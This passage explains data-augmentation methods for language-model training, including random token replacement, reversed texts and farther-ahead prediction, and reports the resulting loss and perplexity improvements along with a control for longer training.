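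Without augmentation, the loss reached its lowest point, 4.015, after 16 epochs and then rose steadily. When the researchers replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones but still trained the model to predict the original tokens, the loss fell to 3.841 after 28 epochs. They also tried replacing fewer tokens, having the model read half of the texts backwards, and sometimes having it predict a token further ahead than the next one. Together, these three changes lowered the loss to 3.805. Overall, perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, fell from about 55 to 45.

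As in Sennrich and colleagues' work on translation, the damaged input does little harm because the answers come from real text. Longer training can't explain the gain, because the model without augmentation also read its text up to 100 times, which serves as a control for simply copying the data, and Chen and colleagues compared each method at its best point.
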